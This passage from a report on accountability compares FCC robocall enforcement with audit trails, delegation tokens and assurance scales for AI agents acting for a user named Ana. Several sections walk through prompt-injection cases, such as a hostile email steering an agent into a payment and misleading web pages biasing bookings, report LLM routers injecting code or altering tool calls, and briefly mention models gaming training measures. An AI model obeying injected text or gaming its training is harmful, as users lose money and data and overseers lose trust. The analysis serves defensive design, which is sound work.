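- **September 29, 2025:** The FCC emails a notice that gives it 14 days to answer the old requests.
- **August 27, 2026:** The FCC orders it to answer or explain itself, and allows another 14 days.
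- **November 13, 2026:** The FCC deletes its filing.

The FCC took 990 days to enforce a 24-hour deadline. The fastest of the eight cases, against MMN Tech, took 504 days from the first unanswered request.

The eight companies' offence was ignoring 47 requests between them. The FCC only had to show that each company had promised to answer and hadn't, not that any of them had given a call a false grade. In March, the FCC used similar grounds against a company called Belthrough, whose failure to cooperate contradicted its sworn certification, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

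Penalizing silence at least as heavily as a bad answer is sensible, because otherwise dishonest companies would simply not reply. But this mainly catches companies too careless or brazen to respond. A company that answers every request on time, and each time blames a customer who has just disappeared, may go unpunished for much longer.

The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, mostly because of deficient filings rather than false attestations. In August 2025 alone, it removed over 1,200 of the 2,411 companies that it had earlier told to fix their filings. However, a preliminary group of 185 companies had all appeared in at least one traceback.

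A removed company can file again only if two FCC bureaus approve. Its owners may find it easier to start another company. The Traceback Group told the FCC that some groups of providers look like different names for one business. Three of the eight companies (Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream) filed on the same day in April 2024 and have consecutive numbers in the database. A carrier about to do business with one of them would have had good reason to ask whether they were related, although the August order doesn't connect them, and the filings could be a coincidence or the work of a shared filing agent.

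The same problem makes it hard to tell how well warnings work. State attorneys general sent letters to 37 companies in August 2025. Afterwards, 13 were no longer in the database and 19 stopped appearing in tracebacks, according to WisPolitics' *Letters are a continuation of task force's 'Operation Robocall Roundup'*. The attorneys general took this to mean the 19 had stopped carrying suspicious calls. Some may have, but the calls could also have moved to companies that nobody had warned yet.

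### Losing the right to sign

The FCC can also order other companies to block a provider's calls. It did this in June to SK Teleco, which had carried robocalls impersonating Walmart, and removed the company from the database. The FCC gave the companies immediately downstream 30 days to comply (FCC, 2026). NCLC had complained that those companies knew about SK Teleco from numerous tracebacks but kept taking its calls.

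As a third penalty, the Governance Authority can revoke the provider token that a company needs to renew its signing certificate. This should be the natural punishment for false grades. But the FCC reports that by May, the Authority had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only when companies hadn't paid their fees or hadn't supplied the revenue figures used to calculate them. It had revoked others after the FCC took action. It had also contacted some companies about improper grades, and those companies fixed the problem and kept their tokens or got them back.

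The Certification Authorities, which issue the certificates, have faced even less discipline; as far as the FCC knows, none has ever been suspended or removed. A Certification Authority can also be a telephone company, or share an owner with the companies it certifies, and the Governance Authority has no policy on that conflict of interest. FCC staff have heard that certain Certification Authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates used for improper grades, but the evidence is anecdotal and the FCC has asked for better evidence.

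Revocation also has no effect if the recipient doesn't check for it. The Traceback Group found that a small number of companies kept signing calls after losing their certificates.

Telephony has had bodies with the power to punish false grades since the system began, but they have rarely used it for that purpose. The FCC suspects that the Governance Authority waits for overly formal complaints and may be too forgiving. It has proposed that the Governance Authority vet applicants properly, collect information from the Traceback Group and call analytics companies, act on informal reports, and report its actions to the FCC every quarter.

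### What the FCC proposed in May

Those changes are part of a larger set of proposals from May. The most demanding ones concern the *upstream provider*, the company that hands over a call. A telephone company must now take reasonable steps to ensure that its upstream providers aren't sending it a high volume of illegal traffic, but it can choose the steps. The FCC would require measures that prevent illegal calls in general and would specify the minimum measures.

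A carrier would have to learn who owns 10% or more of an upstream provider, check whether the provider's address is a real place of business, and speak to one of the people in charge. It would also check the provider's website for warning signs, such as stock or AI-generated staff photos, and compare the provider's details with those of providers it had already dropped. It would then have to monitor the provider's calls and stop service if the evidence gave it an objectively reasonable basis for concluding that the provider was sending illegal ones.

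The FCC thinks it can ask more of carriers dealing with other providers than of carriers dealing with ordinary customers, because there are only about 11,000 providers but 471 million retail telephone connections. It also asked whether 30 days is a reasonable limit for acting on evidence. ZipDX suggested considering 72 hours if the upstream provider can't resolve the problem.

The FCC asked whether it should hold a carrier responsible when the carrier "knew or should have known" that an upstream provider was sending illegal calls. This question may matter more than the checklist, because a carrier could complete every item on a checklist and still deliberately overlook illegal calls. Under this standard, the companies downstream of SK Teleco would have had trouble explaining why numerous tracebacks weren't enough to alert them.

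For the grades, the FCC proposed to:

- write the A, B and C levels and their tests into federal rules;
- accept two kinds of proof that a customer may use a number, which are the signer's own assignment of the number and, at least for some customers, a delegate certificate;
- reject a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which is what Lingo relied on for the fake Biden calls;
- ban companies from willfully giving a grade that is too high or too low;
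- ban them from selling grades or using them to pressure customers.

Proving that a company willfully gave a false grade is harder than proving that the grade was wrong, because the FCC would need evidence of what the company knew. The list of acceptable proof helps, because a company that has neither assigned the number nor seen a certificate for it would find it harder to say that it misunderstood the rules.

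The FCC expects these checks to cost little for companies that already vet their business partners, and more for wholesalers with many upstream providers and for companies that have never done any vetting. It asked whether small providers need more flexibility and whether carriers will pass the costs on. It also left open the option of making the checks best practices instead of rules. ATIS, which publishes the grading standard, has argued in a related proceeding that "standards are not a proxy for regulations", and that a regulator should do its own analysis before making a standard compulsory.

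In September, 49 state and territory attorneys general backed stronger rules (State Attorneys General, 2026). They want the FCC to act quickly, set base penalties for companies that don't monitor their upstream providers or that break the caller-ID rules, and make companies keep their vetting records, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Jones Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen Know Your Upstream Provider*. Those records would be useful to the attorneys general, who sue robocallers. The FCC proposes that companies keep the records for at least four years, the time limit for bringing some robocall cases.

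The proposed robocall scorecard would add public embarrassment to these penalties. But Kerbs objects that it covers only retail carriers, and if so, it would do little about companies like the eight in November.

### Keeping the blame with the company that knows

When a telephone company hires another firm to sign its calls, the FCC's 2024 rule still requires the company to choose every grade and use its own certificate on every call. These requirements determine who can be punished for a false grade.

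Suppose a specialist signs calls for 200 telephone companies with its own certificate, and one of them gives false A's. Ana's telephone company would see only the specialist's name, and if it stopped trusting the specialist, it would also stop trusting the other 199 companies. The specialist could say it only signed what its client sent, and the client could say it left the grading to the specialist. If each call carries the client's own certificate instead, the certificate identifies the client responsible for the false A's, and the Governance Authority can revoke that client's token without harming the others.

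The rule still leaves a gap because some resellers aren't required to sign calls themselves. The FCC has proposed that the company that serves the caller directly should decide the attestation grade.

Agents need a rule like this even more. If a tool provider's gateway signs for hundreds of booking companies, the airline must likewise trust all of them or none.

### An audit trail for agents

If Ana's agent pays $450 for a flight when she wanted to spend at most $300, nobody has to answer questions about it within 24 hours. A traceback would also need records that the companies in the chain may not keep, or may keep in forms that can't be matched.

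*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common set of records for the IETF to standardize. One of its examples is close to Ana's case. A user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and can't tell which of the three agents is to blame.

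In their design, each party records its own part:

| Record | What it covers | In Ana's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user and the agent said to each other, including approvals | The platform records "Friday, at most $300" |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | The platform records what it handed to the booking company |
| Action | What happened where the request took effect | The airline records the new flight and the charge |
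| Authorization transition | A change in what the agent may do | The platform records that Ana raised her limit, or withdrew it |

Every record contains a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole task, and a parent identifier, which points to the record before it. These travel with the request, for example in a web header or inside an access token. Simplified, the trail for the $450 flight might look like this:

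```text
int-001  platform          Ana: move QX7P2M to Friday, at most $300
del-002  platform          to booking company, limit $300      parent int-001
del-003  booking company   to gateway, flight EX412, no limit  parent del-002
act-004  airline           EX412 booked, $450 charged          parent del-003
```

An investigator working backwards from the charge would see that the booking company left out the limit when it handed the task to the gateway. The airline couldn't have known about the limit, and the booking company would have to explain the omission.

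The booking company could write a false record that includes the limit, but the gateway's record of what it received would contradict it. Having each party keep its own record, instead of trusting one observer, exposes the conflict but doesn't show which company is lying. The investigator could determine that if the booking company had signed the task it sent and the gateway had kept a copy, much as each telephone company signs for its own diversion of a call.

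The design also includes remote attestation of the software that produced a record. Records go into a transparency log, where companies can add them but nobody can remove them. The log returns a receipt, so the booking company couldn't rewrite its record after Ana complained, though it could still have entered a false one originally.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want a service independent of the agent to keep the records, because an agent's own records can't by themselves settle a dispute with somebody else. They acknowledge that their design doesn't solve the problems of a service that refuses to record what happened, operators that all collude, or a model that pursues the wrong goals. A full record of Ana's instructions would reveal a lot about her, so they suggest that the public log might hold only a digest of the conversation.

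The proposal would supply evidence but no penalties. It would not oblige the booking company to answer an investigator, and nobody could remove the company from anything if it didn't. The proposal is also at an early stage. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), with support from Birkholz and from Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on July 6. The two authors published a new version of their design in September.

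Sweeney (2026) replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list and asked for guidance on chains in which some companies use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. In Ana's case, if the gateway calls the airline with its own API key, there may be no token to carry the trace identifier. The trace would then stop just before the charge unless the identifier was sent in a header.

### What a platform tells the model company

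Model companies already receive claims about users from the platforms those users are on. For example, platforms can send OpenAI a fixed code for each user in the `safety_identifier` field of its API. In its 2025 documentation, OpenAI recommended generating this code by hashing the user's name or email address. OpenAI can then recognize when the same user repeatedly breaks its rules without learning who the user is.

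The platform relays this code without separately signing it. OpenAI can check the API key that came with the request, which identifies an account, but it can't check that the code belongs to one real person. A platform could give an abusive user a new code every day, or give all its users the same one. If Ana's request passes through a router, OpenAI may receive the router's key, along with a code that the router copied, changed or made up.

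The code identifies a platform's user to OpenAI, much as caller ID identifies a caller, but it has no signature or attestation grade. If the platform is honest, OpenAI can use the code to act against one bad user without cutting off the platform's other users. If the platform is dishonest, OpenAI can act against the account whose key it received, but that account may belong to the router.

### Who can expel a liar, and who pays

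The airline's options depend on which kind of claim turned out to be false:

| False claim | Who can exclude the company that made it | How far the exclusion reaches | Who is likely to bear the loss at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller-ID grade | The FCC; the Governance Authority, for signing | All US telephone networks | The person who answers the call |
| A token from an outside login server | The airline's authorization server | One airline | Ana or the airline |
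| A platform's signature on a payment mandate | The wallet or the card network | Everyone who uses that wallet or network | Unsettled; AP2 leaves disputes to others |
| An operator's signed web request | Each website, or a security provider that keeps a list | One website, or that provider's customers | Ana or the website |
| A user code sent to a model company | The model company | One model company | Whoever the user harms |

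Only the FCC can exclude a company from a whole industry, and only in the United States. An operator that one airline refuses can keep working with the others, which may never hear about the refusal.

Agents have one advantage over telephone calls, though, because a company that acts on a false claim can lose money itself. A telephone company usually loses nothing when Ana is cheated by a fraudulent call it delivered, but an airline that charges her $450 by mistake may have to refund her. The airline therefore has a reason to care whether the gateway's claims are true, and it can protect itself by contract. The tool provider would repay the airline for any change that Ana hadn't approved, and would recover the money from the booking company if the booking company had misled it. Demands for repayment would follow the chain back as a traceback does, and each company would want good records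 so that it could recover what it had paid.

Airlines already deal with travel agencies roughly this way. But the bill stops at the first company that can't pay, so a booking company with no assets could send false claims for months and then close without paying.

A deposit would help, and a rough calculation shows how large it would have to be. Lying is profitable if

extra profit per false request × false requests per day × days until exclusion > deposit + cost of starting again under a new name + value of the honest business lost

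As a hypothetical example, suppose a company earns 50 cents from each false claim and makes 1,000 a day. If other companies exclude it after a week, it has made $3,500, and the threat of losing a $10,000 deposit would make lying unprofitable. If exclusion takes 504 days, as it did for MMN Tech, the company has made $252,000, and losing the deposit wouldn't deter it. The speed of exclusion therefore matters at least as much as the size of the penalty, and a group of companies sharing evidence might well act faster than the FCC.

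A trial could test whether such a group would enforce honesty. Several airlines, platforms and tool providers would agree on common terms, and testers would send requests for which they knew the right answer. Some would come from accounts with no connection to the booking. In others, a cooperating company would deliberately remove the spending limit and claim that it hadn't. The organizers would measure how many of the false claims anyone noticed, how many days passed before most of the airlines refused the company responsible, and whether the customer got her money back from that company or from whichever one was closest. The testers would then register a new company with the same owners and try to get it admitted to the group.

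Enforcement would be hardest to test against a large company. The eight providers that the FCC cut off in November were easy to do without, but TNS also found false A-level attestations at certain top carriers, and no telephone company could refuse all of Verizon's calls. An airline that gets a quarter of its bookings through one platform would have similar difficulty refusing that platform's requests. If the group fined the platform for a false claim and the platform paid, that would be better evidence that enforcement works than the expulsion of any number of small operators.

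## When the credentials are valid and the request is wrong

Fines, deposits and exclusion only work against a company that has made a false claim. Ana can still end up on the wrong flight when every company has told the truth and every signature is valid. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, an essay on standards for agent identity, argues that none of the current proposals can show that an agent is still doing what its user wanted, because the delegation token is passed along but the user's preference is not. The proposals can establish which agent is calling, and some set careful limits on what it may do.

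In the essay's example, a travel agent program with permission to search for hotels connects to a hotel-booking server. The server sends text promoting one hotel chain to the agent's model, and the agent then recommends that chain although another hotel would suit the user better. Nobody forged anything and the agent stayed within its permissions, so an investigator who checked every token would find nothing wrong.

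Stronger identification doesn't help much with this problem. Some proposals take a fingerprint of an agent's instructions, tools and model settings when it registers, so that services can notice if they change. This would reveal a replaced toolset, but not a misleading web page the agent had just read. Good credentials could make the problem worse, because an airline that has verified a complete chain of signatures has less reason to ask Ana whether she wants this ticket.

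The essay is a little too sweeping, since a signed payment mandate does carry some of what Ana wants, and the essay itself calls mandates the right idea. But a mandate covers only what somebody thought to write down. Ana's $300 limit is easy to include, while her preference for a quiet hotel or for the card that earns her points usually stays in the conversation, if she mentions it at all.

### Three ways for Ana's request to go wrong

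Suppose Ana asks for a Friday flight at no more than $300, and only if she can still get a refund. Her request might fail in any of these ways:

- A fault in the gateway replaces the Friday flight with a Sunday one.
- The booking agent reads a web page that somebody wrote to mislead it, and picks a $299 flight over an equally good one at $180.
- The platform summarizes the task for the booking company and leaves out the refund, so the agent buys a ticket that Ana can't cancel.

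| Approach | Gateway changes the day | Web page misleads the agent | Summary drops the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissued login tokens | Miss it, unless the token includes the date | Miss it, and may not limit the price either | Miss it, unless the token includes the condition |
| Tokens that can only be narrowed | Detect it if a restriction gives the date | Limit the price to $300 | Detect it if the platform added the condition to the token |
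| User-signed transactions | Detect it if the signed terms identify the flight | Ana may notice if she approves the final price; otherwise they limit it to $300 | Detect it if the signed terms include refunds |
| Identified agents and operators | Miss it, but name a company to complain to | Miss it, but name a company to complain to | Miss it, but name a company to complain to |
| Graded attestation | Misses it, but shows who signed | Misses it, and every grade may be correct | Misses it, and every grade may be correct |

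Most importantly, Ana's condition has to reach the airline in a form its software can compare with the booking. A plain signed request that includes the date would work better here than an elaborate chain of tokens that omits it. As with the signed mandates, no approach makes it possible to recognize the $299 flight as a mistake from the request alone.

### Requests altered on the way

The gateway's error is fairly easy to detect if somebody signed the correct flight details earlier. A change made before anyone has signed anything is much harder to detect. The router handles the model's tool call before the platform receives it, and Liu and colleagues report that no model provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the model and the customer. If the router changes the date, the platform may sign the wrong date without detecting the change.

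The measurements so far cover model routers, not gateways like the one between Ana's booking company and the airline. Liu and colleagues caught one of 28 paid routers (3.6%) and eight of 400 free ones (2%) injecting malicious code, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A single paid case is too little evidence to conclude that paid routers are worse.

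Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. If those responses were independent, an injection rate above about 0.09% would be unlikely, but they weren't, because each service answered similar requests many times. The requests were also harmless, standalone questions about code and software setup. A router that tampers only during long conversations, or only when an agent has valuable credentials, could have passed the test, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

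Wu and colleagues also found discrepancies that a search for malicious code would miss. They compared the relays' answers with those of the official GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 services. At seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others, answers from at least one model differed enough to be flagged. The gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and a flag doesn't prove that the relay substituted another model. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (pieces of text that a model reads, not credentials) than the official service did for identical requests. The surplus might be an accounting difference or text that the relay added to the user's request. The customer can't tell which, and Ana's platform would have the same difficulty if its router added its own instructions.

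Ordinary software faults can alter many more requests than dishonest routers do. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) followed tool calls from the model to the program meant to run them, with no attacker involved. With one way of launching programs through Windows PowerShell, 737 of one model's 1,165 calls were altered, 662 of them at a value containing a space. A surname such as "de la Cruz" could cause this error. Nearly all the changes in the study's main set of tasks came from two PowerShell setups, so the rate is weak evidence about other systems. Most of the failures were also obvious. In 492 of 524 affected runs of four models, the receiving program rejected the first altered call. But a rejection can mislead the model, and some models responded by rewriting a correct command.

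Model providers could sign their responses so that the platform can verify a tool call whichever router delivered it. Xie and colleagues would instead run the router in protected hardware and use remote attestation to show the platform which software is handling its traffic. Either measure would help against a router that changes $300 to $900, but not if the model misunderstood Ana, because the platform would then receive the model's mistaken instruction unaltered.

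### How a program misuses authority it really has

The misleading web page is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses authority it legitimately holds. Bucci and colleagues explain the problem with a compiler, a program that translates code. Bob runs the compiler as a service, and it has all of his permissions. Alice tells it which file to translate and where to put the result. She can't write to Bob's billing log, but she names the log as the destination, and the compiler overwrites it. Alice was allowed to use the compiler, and the compiler was allowed to write to the log. The damage happened because Alice chose the output file and the compiler used Bob's permission to open it.

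A booking agent that uses one credential for thousands of travellers' bookings is in the same position as the compiler. A token that covers only booking QX7P2M protects the other bookings, because the token specifies both the permission and the booking it applies to.

Surapani and colleagues describe how the problem changes with agents. A language model decides what to do, and its decision can vary with the wording of what it reads. Authority is spread over several people, programs and companies. The attacker also doesn't have to call the agent directly, because the malicious request can sit in an email or a document until the agent reads it. In their example, it goes like this:

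1. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message whose text asks for a payment.
3. It hands the matter to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was only to read.
4. The finance agent sends the payment request with a valid credential.
5. The payment service recognizes the caller and pays. It has no way of knowing that the idea came from a stranger's email.

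A read-only token that nobody could widen would have stopped the payment only if the finance agent had to use it. If the finance agent has its own standing permission to make payments, it can use that instead, and the restriction on the first agent does not prevent the payment.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may authorize one. The booking agent may use a fare page to learn that EX412 leaves at nine, but the page can't authorize it to cancel Ana's return flight, however official the text looks. A person would usually see the difference, but a language model reads Ana's instruction and the page as one stretch of text. Software around the model therefore has to track where each value came from and refuse a cancellation that originated in a web page. Only the booking company can do this, because the airline never sees what the booking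 agent read.

### Conditions that get lost between agents

The platform left out the refund without anyone attacking the system. Surapani and colleagues call this kind of failure the *transitive delegation problem*. One agent summarizes the user's task, and a second agent receives only part of the description and calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. They describe the result as "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization."

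Limits on authority can disappear in the same way as Ana's conditions. An agent that only has to summarize a document may receive permission to edit it because the first agent had that permission. Tokens that can only be narrowed let the first agent pass on less authority, but they don't require it to. They also can't restore a condition the first agent left out.

A token can also remain valid after its task is finished, so an agent that retries after a lost confirmation may repeat the change, as with reused payment mandates. Surapani and colleagues propose that services consider whether the task is finished and how often the agent has already acted, as well as when the token expires.

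*Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* proposes sending a separate, tamper-evident record of the user's preferences along with the permission. The booking agent would then see Ana's refund condition even if the platform's summary omitted it. This seems the most direct remedy, but software would have to extract the preferences from a conversation, and it could also leave out the condition. The record would raise the same privacy problem as a stated purpose in a token, so the essay proposes disclosing to each company only what it needs.

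### What happened when email forwarders signed their changes

Email has long had trouble with intermediaries that change messages, and engineers have already tried adding a signed record at each hop. When Example Air emails Ana, its server signs the message using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The airline also publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Through a policy system called DMARC, the airline can ask other mail systems to reject messages sent in its name that fail both checks.

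Suppose the message goes to Ana's old college address. The college adds the line "Scanned for viruses" and forwards the message to her current email provider. The college's server isn't on the airline's list, and the extra line invalidates the airline's signature, so a genuine message looks forged.

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was meant to fix this. The IETF published it as an experiment, RFC 8617, in July 2019. With ARC, the college does three things before it forwards the message:

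1. It records the result of its own checks, for example that the airline's signature was valid on arrival.
2. It signs the message in its new form, with the extra line.
3. It seals its record together with those of any earlier forwarders.

Ana's provider can then verify that the college made this record, but not that the record is true. A fraudster could write a message in a bank's name, send it through his own server, and attach a signed, false record that the bank's signature was valid when the message arrived. The provider therefore has to decide which forwarders to trust.

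Adams and Levine (2026) argue in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that this is largely why ARC failed on the open internet, and they sum up the main lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust." Mail providers needed a reputation for every forwarder, but there are far too many forwarders and they change constantly. Even early adopters fell back on lists of forwarders they trusted. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed, so Ana's provider couldn't tell an added virus notice from an added link to a fake login page. ARC was useful inside single organizations, where the operators already controlled all the servers.

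They want the IETF to label ARC "Historic" and want mail companies to stop deploying it across the internet. Seth Blank (2026), who co-wrote ARC, objected early in the year that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. In a later message in the thread *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment*, he was more comfortable with retiring it before a successor was ready. The IETF's list archive shows that at the end of July the working group was still evaluating whether it had consensus, so ARC was still officially an experiment. In August, members were debating whose reputation matters in an ARC chain.

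The successor, DKIM2, requires less trust in the forwarder. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a forwarder that changes a message adds a "recipe" for undoing the change. The college's recipe might amount to "keep lines 1 to 12 and drop line 13". Ana's provider follows it to recover the airline's original text and then checks the airline's own signature, so it no longer has to trust the college about what the airline wrote.

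Each DKIM2 signature also covers the sender's and recipient's addresses for that hop. If a spammer takes one validly signed message and sends it to a million other people, those people's email providers can see that the addresses don't match. Providers still have to judge whether a forwarder's changes are harmful, because a recipe can accurately record the addition of a fake login link. But they can now see which forwarder added the link and hold that forwarder responsible.

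DKIM2 isn't finished. The November 1 version of the specification was still a working-group draft, although the group had planned to submit all its documents for approval by the end of 2025, according to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*. The group has adopted a companion guide, Herr's *DKIM2 Best Practices* (2026), but put it on hold until mail companies have more experience with the protocol. So email provides good evidence that ARC's method is weak, but very little yet about how well DKIM2 works.

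If a booking company signs a statement that the platform's request was valid when it arrived, the airline has to trust the booking company. Mail providers couldn't manage that kind of trust at scale. The booking company can avoid the problem by attaching the text the platform signed, as is done in records of diverted calls, but that text will still lack any refund condition the platform dropped before signing.

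### Limiting the harm when nobody can prove intent

Bucci and colleagues don't think a service has to know what an agent is trying to do. If Ana wants an agent to check her bank balance, she shouldn't give it permission to spend her money. Then it can't spend any, even if text on a web page leads it to try. If harm still occurs, each party in the chain holds the next one responsible, so Ana doesn't need to know which company made the mistake.

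This is a good reply to much of the sceptics' case. Ana's misled agent costs her an extra $119, but the same agent with the tool provider's general API key could have cancelled a stranger's holiday. The reply also doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but they want a separate program to make the final decision, partly because models sometimes learn to satisfy the training measure while defeating its purpose.

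It works less well when several harmless permissions add up to a harmful one. An agent may be allowed to read Ana's medical file and to send email. If it is misled, it can use both permissions to send her file to a stranger. To catch this, the email service would need a record of what the agent had read earlier. Attribution doesn't help much here either, because the platform can refund $119 but can't undo the disclosure of her diagnosis.

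Narrow permissions are also hard to choose, because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. If Ana starts with very few, the agent keeps asking for more, and Bucci and colleagues expect consent fatigue to eventually lead her to grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. Surapani and colleagues suggest varying the checks with the risk. An agent could read fares with a narrow token, without asking Ana, while a payment or a deletion would need her fresh approval. That seems about right for a flight change, provided few of her tasks involve many payments.

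Finally, attribution needs records that outlast the credentials. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* points out that when a problem surfaces two weeks later, the short-lived tokens involved have expired and the agent that used them may no longer exist. An audit trail like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would have to provide those records.

### How to compare the designs

None of these studies compares the five approaches on the same misled agents. A fair comparison would test each design with the same model, tasks and airline system, and include a baseline in which the agent simply has Ana's password. Testers would write down every condition of each task beforehand. They would then introduce an altered message, a misleading page or an incomplete summary, separately and in combination, and leave some tasks unchanged.

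Surapani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed criteria for judging narrow permissions, and suggest measuring more than the share of attacks stopped. A system that refuses every request stops every attack. For Ana's request, the comparison would need at least these measurements:

| Measurement | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong requests that the airline accepted | It booked Sunday |
| Harm from each one, including what nobody can undo | $119 lost, or a medical file disclosed |
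| Correct requests that it refused | It rejected a refundable Friday fare |
| Burden on the user | Ana got nine questions and read two |
| Delay | The change took four seconds longer |
| Success in finding the company at fault | Investigators blamed the gateway, but the platform had dropped the condition |

Zhou and Zhang would also measure the unauthorized acts that remained possible. An agent might ignore the misleading page in 99 runs out of 100 and still have a credential that could cancel every booking at the airline. If we counted only what the agent did, that design would look nearly as safe as one that let the agent change only a single flight.

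The path between the model and the airline would have to stay fixed, because it can affect the results more than the things being tested. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, one model completed 29 more of 135 tasks than another when their tool calls arrived unchanged, but two or three fewer when the calls went through PowerShell. Routers also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. The testers should therefore connect directly to the model provider and add routers only as a separate condition.

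The testers would also need many different tasks, about 430 per design, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a design that lets through 5% of wrong requests from one that lets through 10%. The people playing Ana should approve purchases on their own phones while doing other things, so that the test includes consent fatigue. Before the agent starts looking, the testers would have to ask each person which flight she would choose, because a $299 flight can meet every written condition and still be the wrong one.

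## What a grade for agent requests would have to say

No grade can show the airline that Ana would have preferred the $180 flight. A grade could show how well somebody had identified her, what she had approved, and whether her terms had reached the airline intact. Caller ID reduces what a telephone company knows to one letter, but for an agent's request that letter would have to merge four separate things:

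- how anyone identified the principal;
- what established her authority for this particular act;
- whether the request arrived unaltered;
- whether the signer knows this at first hand or is relaying another company's claim.

A request can come with strong proof of identity but weak proof of authority, or the reverse. An employer may know exactly who Ana is even though nobody has checked the price. A platform may have a perfect record of a $300 limit set by a customer who signed up under a false name. If both requests get a B, the airline can't tell from the grade whether to ask about the price or the customer's identity.

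### Separate scales for logins

NIST once rated a whole login with a single level of assurance. The weakest part of the login set the level, according to a copy of NIST's later guidelines hosted by OpenID Foundation Japan. *Vectors of Trust* (Richer and Johansson, 2018) gives the example of a whistleblower with an anonymous account and a very strong login key. Nobody has checked the whistleblower's identity, so the account gets a low level that doesn't reflect the strength of the key.

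NIST replaced the single level with three scales in 2017. NIST's *Change Log* gives the reason as a growing need to treat the strength of a login independently of confidence in who the person is. The current scales, in outline, are:

| Level | Identity proofing: who is this person? | Authentication: is the same person logging in? | Federation: can another service rely on the login? |
|---|---|---|---|
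| 1 | Checks that limit large-scale attacks and invented identities | Minimal protection, mainly against password attacks | A signed statement, which may be valid at several services |
| 2 | Checks that also resist basic forgery and theft of documents | More than one factor, with a phishing-resistant option | A statement for one service, under an agreement made beforehand |
| 3 | Checks that resist advanced forgery, made in person or under remote supervision | Phishing resistance required | The user also proves to the service itself that she holds a login device or key |

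The airline can't see how Ana's employer checked her identity or how she logged in. NIST's *Federation Assurance Level (FAL)* therefore requires the login service to report the levels it reached, even if the airline asked for higher ones. If the login service makes no claim about identity proofing, the airline can't assume even level 1.

These scales can grade Ana's login but not her agent's request. NIST says its guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines or access to APIs on a person's behalf. NextgenID's *IAL3 and the Identity Assurance Problem in Agentic AI* argues that asking for an agent's identity assurance level makes no sense, and that a service should ask who checked and authenticated the human behind the agent. NextgenID sells identity checks at the highest level, but the argument follows from NIST's definition of "person", which covers only natural persons.

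Vectors of Trust is more flexible. It describes a login with a short string such as `P1.Cc.Ab`, whose capital letters each stand for a component: identity proofing (P), the credential used (C), how the login service manages that credential (M), and how the login service's statement about the user reaches the service relying on it (A). The components must stay separate, and leaving one out means making no claim about it. P2 can mean different things under different sets of definitions, so every vector must come with the web address of its definitions.

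Such codes are easy to misread. In the standard's own example, `Cc` stands for proof of a shared key, but the standard's table of values defines `Cc` as a shared secret such as a password and `Cd` as proof of a shared key.

### Scales for agents

Several proposals from this year define levels for agents:

| Proposal | Level | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues: agent's identity | 0 | The agent issues its own identity |
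| | 1 | A WIMSE system issues it |
| | 2 | An enterprise login service manages it |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues: token | A | Somebody configured a fixed token in advance |
| | B | An administrator assigned it |
| | C | The user consented at the time, and the server kept evidence |
| Sharif | L0 | Nothing |
| | L1 | An issuing authority signed the agent's credential |
| | L2 | The service also trusts that authority |
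| | L3 | The authority also verified where the code came from, and the agent passed an automated security scan |
| | L4 | A qualified person also audited the agent, and services check for cancellation |
| Louie | 0 | Somebody checked the user's identity once |
| | 1 | The user has a reusable credential |
| | 2 | She approved one exact transaction |
| | 3 | She gave an agent limits in advance |
| | 4 | Both sides have verified identities |
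| | 5 | Everyone in a network does |

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating identity from authority. However, its levels describe how an organization has set up its agents, not what a company knows about one request, and they don't measure how well anyone identified Ana. Level A is also the weakest token, the reverse of caller ID, so an airline that received an A without knowing its scheme could make a serious mistake.

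*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) grades agents on a single scale, so a service can compare two numbers and reject any agent below its minimum. But L2 depends on the service's own list of trusted authorities, so the same agent may be L2 at one airline and L1 at another. Even an agent with a full manual audit drops to L1 if the airline hasn't approved its issuer, and the grade then doesn't reflect the audit. The scale also doesn't cover Ana's approval.

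The ladder in *The Five Levels of Verified Identity For the Agent Economy* (Louie, 2026) covers approval, but it ranks a limit set in advance above approval of an exact transaction. That may be the right order for describing what a product can do, but Ana's approval of the exact $280 charge is better evidence that she wanted it. Louie's article promotes Proof, which sells the identity services the article describes.

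### Ana's request, graded twice

The scales below illustrate how a grade for one request might work. The P levels come from the default values in Vectors of Trust. The G and U levels, and the worked example that uses them, are invented for this report.

| Level | P: who the principal is | G: authority for this act | U: whether the request is unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody checked | A general credential, such as an API key | The signer can't tell who sent it |
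| 1 | She supplied her own details, which stay the same over time | Permission for this kind of act | It came over a protected connection from a known company |
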